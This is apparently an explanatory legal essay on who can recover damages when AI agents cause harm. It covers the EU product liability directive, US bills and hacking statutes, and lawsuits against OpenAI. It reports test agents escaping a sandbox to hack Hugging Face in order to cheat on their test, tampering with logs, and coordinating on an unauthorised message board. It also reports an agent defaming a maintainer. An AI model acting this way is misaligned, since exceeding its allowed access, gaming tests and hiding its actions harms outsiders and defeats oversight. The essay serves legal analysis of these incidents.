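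The directive exempts free and open-source software, whose code anyone may use, change and share, if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. So a hobbyist who posts such an agent online is not liable, but a company that builds that code into a commercial product is liable for its defects. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes. Januschewsky suspects that a free tool on a company's website is not exempt. He is probably right, because the directive covers products that businesses give away. If Daniel had used a hobbyist's agent, Grace would have no manufacturer to sue.

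### Four claimants

Under Article 5, any natural person (a human being, not a company) can claim without having bought anything. But the claim must begin with death or personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Suppose Larkfield's agent went on sale in Germany in 2027 and harmed four claimants there.

Omar has the strongest claim. A delivery robot controlled by the agent mounted the pavement as he was walking to work and broke his leg. He can recover his medical costs and lost wages, compensation for pain as far as national law allows, and compensation for psychological harm if it is medically recognised. Grace has much the same claim for her burns. She can also claim for her furniture, and Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deduction for property damage no longer applies.

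Daniel's sister, Miriam, shares an online folder with him. He tells the agent to free up some space, and it deletes her photographs. She can recover the cost of restoring them, but if a free backup exists, she has no material loss. If the photographs cannot be restored, they have almost no market value, so her award will depend on whether national law compensates her for distress.

Miriam cannot claim for any deleted file that she also used for work, though she could claim for a damaged laptop that she used both at home and at work. The European Parliament and Council set the stricter rule for data because they feared too many lawsuits. The directive also does not cover leaks, so if the agent had published the photographs instead of deleting them, she would have to claim under data-protection law.

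Ruth cannot claim under the directive for her damaged reputation or lost fees. Reputation is not on the list of damage it covers, and the lost fees are pure economic loss. A recital excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination when they occur on their own. If the false accusation gave her a medically recognised depressive illness, she could try to claim for the illness and for earnings she lost because of it. She still could not recover the fees she lost because clients believed the accusation, so defamation law is the better route.

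The fourth claimant is a small company whose servers the agent has hacked. It cannot claim because it is not a natural person, and even a natural person could not claim for business data. Its customers could claim for private files that the agent destroyed, and an insurer that had compensated them could take over their claims. A two-person business may be as helpless against Larkfield as Miriam is, though a large company can perhaps look after itself. A self-employed person would be little better off, since equipment used only for work is also excluded.

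### Evidence and presumptions

Article 9 helps claimants get some of the evidence that Grace lacked in negligence. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order Larkfield to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. Larkfield may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that Grace can understand. Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing rules, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith. But the article applies only to the parties to the case, so if Grace sues Larkfield alone, she must rely on national law to get Daniel's logs.

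Under Article 10 the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several presumptions can help. The court presumes a defect if Larkfield fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the agent breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use. Omar might rely on the malfunction presumption, since delivery robots should not drive into pedestrians. A missing log can also count as a breach if the law required the product to keep one. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

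A further presumption covers complicated technology. If proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, Grace need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the agent works. This would change little in England, where the normal standard is already "more likely than not", but many continental courts demand a high degree of probability. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". This may be unlawful, because the directive generally forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient. Larkfield can rebut all of these presumptions.

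### Larkfield's defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. Larkfield can update its agent at any time, so it could seldom use the defence.

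The development-risk defence is more promising. Larkfield would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the agent. Much depends on how the court describes the defect. Perhaps no known test would have revealed that the agent would heat a flat with a stove, but a tester could quickly have discovered that it operates dangerous appliances without asking. The second description fits the directive better because, under its recitals, manufacturers should be liable for unexpected behaviour.

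Member states may exclude this defence under certain conditions. Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps the defence for everything except genetic engineering products. A claim over the same fire could therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany.

Grace has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The last condition helps bystanders, who may take months to find out whose agent harmed them. A claim usually expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

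### Which agents and which countries?

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so at first it will cover most agents in use. An update can bring an older agent under the new rules if it modifies the agent substantially, because the agent then counts as a new product from the date of the update. A minor repair does not have this effect.

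Unless specific safety rules define a substantial modification, a change counts as one only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, creates or increases a danger, and was not foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment. Larkfield might therefore argue that it had planned its later upgrades from the start. Grace may have to find out which version was running on the night of the fire and how it differed from the one that first went on sale.

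Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the country's first comprehensive revision of product liability since 1989. In Austria, Januschewsky found that consultation on the draft had closed on 12 November, but on 4 December the government still had no bill before parliament.

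Victims can lose out if a country is late in putting the directive into national law, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law consistently with the directive where they can, and a victim may sometimes sue the state for the loss its delay caused. Neither is a reliable way to recover medical costs.

Northern Ireland must implement the directive too, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out. In the rest of the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old European model. The Act covers "goods", and it is unsettled whether that includes software supplied without a physical medium.

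### The proposal the Commission withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive for people who must prove fault. According to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, it would mainly have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and to presume causation unless the defendant disproved it.

The presumption covered the hardest link to prove, the one between the defendant's fault and the agent's behaviour. Suppose Grace showed that Larkfield had breached a duty to test the agent, that the breach had probably influenced the agent's behaviour, and that this behaviour had caused the fire. The court could then have presumed that the poor testing led the agent to use the stove. If the agent was not classed as high-risk, the court would first have had to find that the link was excessively difficult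 for Grace to prove.

The proposal covered professional operators as well as developers, and it let companies claim for any loss that national fault law recognised, so it could have helped the hacked company. It would have helped less against Daniel, because the presumption applied to a private user only if he had materially interfered with the system's operation or failed to set conditions he was required and able to set. It also would not have created a right to compensation for pure economic loss where national law had none.

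Opponents thought the proposal unnecessary. In Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, a Liberal member of the European Parliament objected that nobody knew of a case that existing law did not cover. Axel Voss, the conservative member handling the proposal, replied that the EU had 27 different liability laws and should harmonise them. Euronews (2025) reported the technology industry's view that the revised product directive already dealt with liability. That view is wrong in the cases of Ruth and the hacked company. National fault law may cover them, but they would still face the problems of proof that the proposal addressed.

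The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, and a year later the parties were still arguing about it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want a new liability law, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari says the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act regulates companies but gives victims no right to damages. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Her comparison makes the case for a new law look weaker than it is, because the new product directive already covers a fire caused by a charger. People with other kinds of loss would need the new law.

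### Is software a product in America?

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and an agent sold by monthly subscription resembles a service. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which services are not products. According to the *Restatement*'s notes, many commentators want courts to treat software as a product.

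Courts also hesitate to impose strict liability for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because people use them as technical tools. An agent that operates a stove resembles the charts more than the encyclopedia.

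A federal court in Florida made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The court allowed a product claim to proceed to the extent that it arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas the app expressed. This was an early ruling by a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. The distinction would help Grace. Ruth's complaint is about words, but she could argue that the defect was the agent's ability to publish accusations without Daniel's approval. Even then, American product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss.

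### Two bills

In September 2025, Senators Durbin, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, proposed a federal bill, the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. It would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises and unreasonably dangerous products. An operator would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer and the operator both contributed to the harm, the court could hold them jointly and severally liable, meaning that the victim could collect the full award from either.

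Durbin and Hawley's bill also helps victims of insolvent or distant developers. If a court could not make Larkfield pay, Grace could recover from the operator as though it were the developer, and the operator could then seek reimbursement. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits. The bill would let individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue, but it does not list companies. Its headings also refer to harm to a "business or consumer", which makes a bystander's right to sue less clear than it should be.

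The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It covers only powerful general-purpose models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without human control. The bill would treat their developers as manufacturers, who could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. A developer could avoid this classification by proving that someone else's unforeseeable alteration had caused the harm, but routine fine-tuning would not be enough.

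The model bill keeps each state's existing defect tests and adds factors for judges to consider, including testing before release, security and human control, meaning whether a person could realistically have prevented the harm. Daniel could hardly have used an off switch while he slept, so the court would look at the limits Larkfield had set in advance and how it monitored the agent. Larkfield would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and if it failed to produce them, the court could draw an inference against it.

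Both bills restrict contracts that shift liability. The senators' bill would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable in contracts with operators and consumers. The institute's bill would also void any clause that requires another firm in the supply chain to reimburse the developer. Under such a clause, Grace could still sue Larkfield, but Larkfield could make a smaller company pay and so would have less reason to make the agent safer.

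According to UIC Law Library's summary, critics of the senators' bill say that it could stifle innovation, that unclear liability could deter startups and that existing laws already offer some protection. Durbin and Hawley reply that the bill prescribes no particular steps and leaves companies free to decide how to make their systems safe. But a startup may not learn whether it did enough until a court decides. The EU faces a similar complaint about cost, and the law firm Covington (2025) expects the EU directive to increase the number of claims.

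The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that liability will fall only on the few companies that train or control frontier models, and not on startups. But the text of the bill also makes deployers jointly liable if the model was defective and their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses such a model, even for their own purposes. If Larkfield's agent ran on a frontier model, Grace could therefore try to recover the full cost of the fire from Daniel, who would then have to seek a contribution from Larkfield.

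## What recourse is there when an agent breaks into a stranger's computers?

Only human beings can claim under the EU's product liability directive, so a company whose servers an agent has hacked cannot use it. Computer-crime law looks more promising. Most countries punish hacking, and American statutes also let victims sue the hacker for their losses. But legislators wrote those statutes with human hackers in mind, and the statutes apply only to someone who broke in knowingly or intentionally. If an agent breaks into a computer without orders, there may be no one who meets that requirement.

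### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people store and share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It ran them as agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should have kept them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began getting out on 8 July. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and went there to cheat, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

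By 13 July the agents had run their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, taken credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of machines. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any software it sent to users, though Dubach points out that this does not prove they touched nothing else. This uncertainty is itself expensive, because a company in this position must work out what the intruder saw, replace every credential that may have leaked and perhaps rebuild machines it no longer trusts.

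noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The message-board figure matters more to an argument that OpenAI was careless, because the agents posted over 70,000 messages on OpenAI's own systems.

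Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd behaviour in its own systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies compared their findings, and OpenAI went public on 21 July.

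Hugging Face learned who had attacked it about nine days after the agents first got into its live systems. That was fast, and it depended on OpenAI having useful records and coming forward. If an agent's operator keeps no records or stays quiet, the victim could wait much longer, which is one argument for agent identifiers.

The agents also stored files for the attack in an account belonging to a customer of a second, unnamed company. They took over a program that a customer of the hosting company Modal was running, although Modal says its own platform remained secure. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) counts four accounts at four other services. The owners of those accounts may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, even with OpenAI's admission.

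### What Hugging Face asked for

Outside court, Hugging Face sought $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' execution records, which are detailed logs of what each agent did. The computing power would be worth almost as much as cash to an AI company, and it would cost OpenAI less than cash if it had spare capacity. The records would help Hugging Face find out what else the agents had seen, and would be the most important evidence in any lawsuit.

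OpenAI has published a 37-page post-mortem of the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It also let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI, the company under investigation, asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their work gives Hugging Face far more information than most victims of hacking get, but a published account is less complete than a full set of logs.

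Even complete logs might be unreliable. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs to hide their cheating. A claimant would need an expert to tell the court which records to believe. Tamper-evident logging, which Yao recommends, would have to protect the logs from the agent as well as the company.

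Hugging Face could negotiate from a fairly strong position because it is well known and its attacker had publicly accepted responsibility. A small business would struggle to get a reply to a request for $100 million, or even $8,000, so it would need a legal claim it could threaten to bring.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Suppose Priya runs a two-person company that takes bookings for exercise classes. Daniel tells Larkfield's agent to get him into a full class. The agent breaks into Priya's server and deletes another customer's booking. Priya pays a specialist $8,000 to find out what happened and secure the server. All of them live in California.

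The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator. A business normally needs losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and the specialist's bill counts toward that amount. This helps Priya, whose loss is purely financial. California's statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, sets no minimum and lets the owner of a computer recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything.

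Both statutes also depend on the defendant's state of mind. The main federal provisions apply to a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation, or who knowingly sends it code and intentionally damages it. Section 502 applies to a person who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or knowingly causes such access. Daniel was trying to get into an exercise class and did not intend to access Priya's server, and nobody at Larkfield had heard of her. If a court requires that a person knew about the break-in, Priya loses against both Daniel and Larkfield.

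Hugging Face could try to rely on what OpenAI's employees knew, since courts generally treat a company as knowing what its staff learn at work. OpenAI's own chronology supports this argument. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July with new restrictions, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

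This is good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of knowledge, because OpenAI could know that agents might escape without knowing that they were inside Hugging Face. American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact to be highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts and repaired flaws they had found. They may have done this badly, but that would not amount to deliberately avoiding the facts.

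A court could instead ask what the people who built the software knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case in which a fault on a trading platform led computer programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the trading program. That made sense because the program always gave the same response to the same input, so the programmer had in effect decided in advance what it would do. Larkfield's engineers did not decide in advance what their agent would do to Priya's server.

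What the agents wrote is more useful as proof that the company could have known about their conduct than as grounds for vicarious liability. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a complaint that says some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" and another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Such words from an employee could help make the company vicariously liable, but that doctrine does not cover software, and the law has no settled way to attribute a program's "knowledge" to its owner. OpenAI later ran the review system it uses in its products on some of the agents' activity and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

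Judges have good reason to be cautious about reading these statutes broadly, because the same words define crimes. A broad reading in Priya's civil claim could also expose Daniel to prosecution for asking for a place in a class. A federal appeals court made a similar point in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009), where it read the federal Act narrowly in a dispute between an employer and a former employee. But if only human knowledge counts, a company that monitors its agents closely is easier to sue than one that doesn't, which is a good reason to read the statutes more broadly.

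California's section 1714.46 stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not close the gap because it does not establish that the defendant knew anything. The federal Act also forbids claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Larkfield would certainly cite that rule if Priya argued that its real mistake was building an agent that hacks.

Congress could settle the matter. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act with separate tests for operators and developers. This makes sense because they know different things. Daniel, the operator, knows what he asked for and which permissions he gave, while Larkfield, the developer, knows how often its agent broke into things during testing. A single test based on knowledge of the particular victim would excuse both. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both developer and operator,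 so it could not have blamed another company's mistake under either test.

### Claims that do not require guilty knowledge

Priya could sue Daniel and Larkfield for negligence without proving that anyone knew about the break-in, but she would then face the rule against recovering pure economic loss. California's Supreme Court applied that rule strictly in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. Local businesses that lost customers could not recover the lost income because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Priya has a stronger claim than those businesses because the agent altered something she owned. She could argue that corrupted data is damaged property, though courts have not agreed on this. The fitness instructors who lost fees while her site was down would find it harder to distinguish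 their losses from those of the local businesses.

In England, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime if the person intended to gain access and knew that it was unauthorised. It gives victims no right to sue, so if Priya were in England, she would depend on negligence and other general torts and would face the same trouble over financial loss.

People whose personal data leaks may also have a claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, or the UK's version of it. The hacked company may be the easiest to claim against. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must prove that its security was appropriate. It also held that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. Priya's customers might therefore claim against her. If she had to pay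 them, she would again have to show that Daniel or Larkfield had wronged her in order to recover the money from them.

### LASST v. OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court over the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny sets out LASST's claims. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, or caused such access, in violation of section 502. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did because it both developed and ran them.

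Section 502 lets only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data sue for damages, and LASST owned nothing that the agents accessed. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks another law. Since 2004, the plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident.

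This theory has support in California precedent. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to the insurer's policy. The work must serve a mission the organisation already had, and hours spent preparing the lawsuit do not count. OpenAI could argue that, for a group whose business is litigation, briefing people about an incident is hard to separate from preparing to sue over it. LASST says it gave three briefings, and their content may matter a good deal.

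LASST wants its legal fees and an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. The word "knowingly" would weaken the order, because OpenAI could deny disobeying it if agents escaped again and no employee noticed until later. An order that required specific safeguards, such as stopping a test as soon as an agent reaches the internet, would be easier to enforce.

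OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called what happened at Hugging Face "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST had acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not doing anything, for what he called structural reasons. The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said in July that he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His statement would not prevent a claim, because a person can knowingly enter a computer without malice, but it would be awkward to explain at trial.

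No victim would receive money if LASST won. LASST has not asked for damages, and the Unfair Competition Law would not allow them. Under that law, a private plaintiff can recover only money or property that the defendant took from it, and OpenAI took no money from Hugging Face. A win could still help indirectly, because under *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942) a California court can sometimes prevent a defendant from disputing an issue it has already lost, even against a new opponent. If a judge found that OpenAI had knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers, Hugging Face might be able to rely on that finding in its own claim. Hugging Face has two years to sue under the federal Act and three under section 502, in each case from the intrusion or the discovery of the damage.

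### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has powers that neither LASST nor Priya has. He opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The suit appears to be the first by an American state over the incident, as Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports, citing the BBC.

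The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies mainly on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law rather than the hacking statutes. Attorney General Bonta therefore has to show that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, but not that anyone knew they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI's own safety publications make its knowledge of the danger fairly easy to show. Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

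A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a blocked highway or foul air over a town. California courts have extended the idea to products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order making former sellers of lead paint pay into a fund to remove it from homes. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, however, refused in 2021 to treat Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids as a nuisance. OpenAI may prefer Oklahoma's approach, but the case against it looks more like a traditional nuisance claim than either of these, because Bonta is complaining about an activity that escaped from the company's premises and damaged a neighbour rather than a lawful product that it sold.

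In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure sandboxes under close monitoring, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, writes that the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents and that the complaint describes only some of the 80-plus as attacks on outsiders.

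Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and said the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That other labs have the same problem may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it does not answer a nuisance claim, because a defendant usually cannot excuse a nuisance by showing that others cause the same harm.

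Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If a state government has to argue over the records, a two-person company is unlikely to get them just by asking.

### Would California's suit pay anyone?

The state is seeking civil penalties, court orders and the profits OpenAI made from practices the state calls risky. None of these remedies is designed to compensate Hugging Face, though each would hurt OpenAI.

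Penalties go to public funds. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of 80 lost-control incidents were one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. Bonta could get much more by counting each person OpenAI misled, though the penalty would then be for what OpenAI told its users rather than for what its agents did to strangers. California's Supreme Court approved roughly that way of counting in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, and ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users.

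Disgorgement is also difficult because the model mainly responsible for the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it may have earned nothing directly. Bonta could argue that OpenAI profited by saving money on safety or by getting other products to market sooner, but he would have to quantify that profit. Since 2024, a California statute has directed money that the attorney general recovers through disgorgement into a state fund for victims of consumer fraud. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, so it seems unlikely to qualify.

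An order to abate the nuisance would be meant to remove a continuing danger. It might require OpenAI to improve its sandboxes or stop some tests, and a court could even order a fund, as in the lead paint case. But such a fund pays to prevent future harm and does not compensate people for past losses. Bonta complains that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments. If he wins, the order may protect others in Priya's position, but it will not repay the $8,000 she has already spent on a specialist.

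In California, private victims can bring public nuisance claims if they suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. Hugging Face would have a good argument that it did, since the agents entered its own machines. A hacked company might therefore be able to use nuisance to get around the knowledge requirement, though nobody has yet brought such a claim over an AI agent's actions.

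An attorney general can ask for damages under other laws, as Florida did in June 2026 when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence and strict liability. That suit concerns harm linked to a chatbot, including to its own users, so a hacked company would not receive money from it either. In late September, Florida also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

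Neither California case appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

### Other companies' tests

Other developers besides OpenAI have had agents enter strangers' systems. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

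On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes agents trying to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and entering an Australian government health database. It also cites a false report to Philadelphia's police and an agent that got past a paywall to Georgia's vote-count data. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are asking only for an injunction, so the university and the Philadelphia police would get no money from this case.

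Some of these outsiders could claim little even from an ideal defendant. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test in which Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Most torts require some damage, and English courts do not normally award damages in negligence for annoyance or a few wasted hours. LASST can use its staff's lost hours as grounds to bring a case in California, but the maintainer, whom the agent actually deceived, might recover nothing for lost time.

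## What can a person do when an agent defames them?

Five months before Claude deceived a software maintainer in the UK test, another agent attacked a different maintainer's reputation. The law protects a person's reputation much better than their time. Defamation is the tort of harming someone's reputation with a false statement, and the victim can recover lost income even without a physical injury. But judges developed the rules for human authors and editors, and many of those rules depend on what a person believed or should have checked.

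### The post about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to speed up some of its code. Shambaugh turned it down because matplotlib requires a human to understand and take part in any new contribution, and because he had set this task aside for beginners.

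On 11 February the agent published a 1,100-word blog post about him, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the first of his four posts on the affair, partly copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he says the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. By his account, it accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, speculated that he felt threatened, and presented "hallucinated details as truth". The agent then posted a link in matplotlib's public discussion with the message "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2026).

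In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and noted that it had created "a permanent public record". It later published an apology but left the original post up.

### The search for the operator

Nobody knew whose agent it was. With a reader's help, Shambaugh collected the agent's public activity from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code and the agent's blog. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether somebody had told the software to attack him. Shambaugh asked people who ran similar agents to check whether this one was theirs. Whoever ran the agent could reply anonymously, as long as they proved it by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts.

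The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the agent a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in his fourth post. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, and switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

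The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The published denial includes the line "I did tell it what to say", which is probably missing a "not", so a court would want the operator to restate it under oath. The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included "Don't stand down", "Your a scientific programming God!" and an instruction not to be an asshole. When the agent reported that people were unhappy about the post, the operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running until six days after the attack.

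Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human was only pretending to be an agent at 5 per cent. He thinks the answer matters little because such attacks are now easy to carry out, whoever starts them, but it matters a great deal for a lawsuit. If the operator ordered the post, the case is ordinary libel, and the agent was just the tool used to write it.

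The best evidence may be gone, because the operator was deleting the virtual machine and the server on which the agent ran, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). American courts can penalise people who destroy evidence when they should expect a lawsuit, but Shambaugh would first need a court's help to learn the operator's name. In England and many American states, he would have to sue within a year of publication, which means by February 2027.

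### Fact or opinion?

In the United States, a person suing for defamation must generally prove a false statement of fact about them, publication to at least one other person, fault, and damage (unless the law presumes it). Shambaugh could easily prove publication and that the page was about him, since the agent put his full name in the title of a public web page. He would have more trouble proving that the page contained a false statement of fact.

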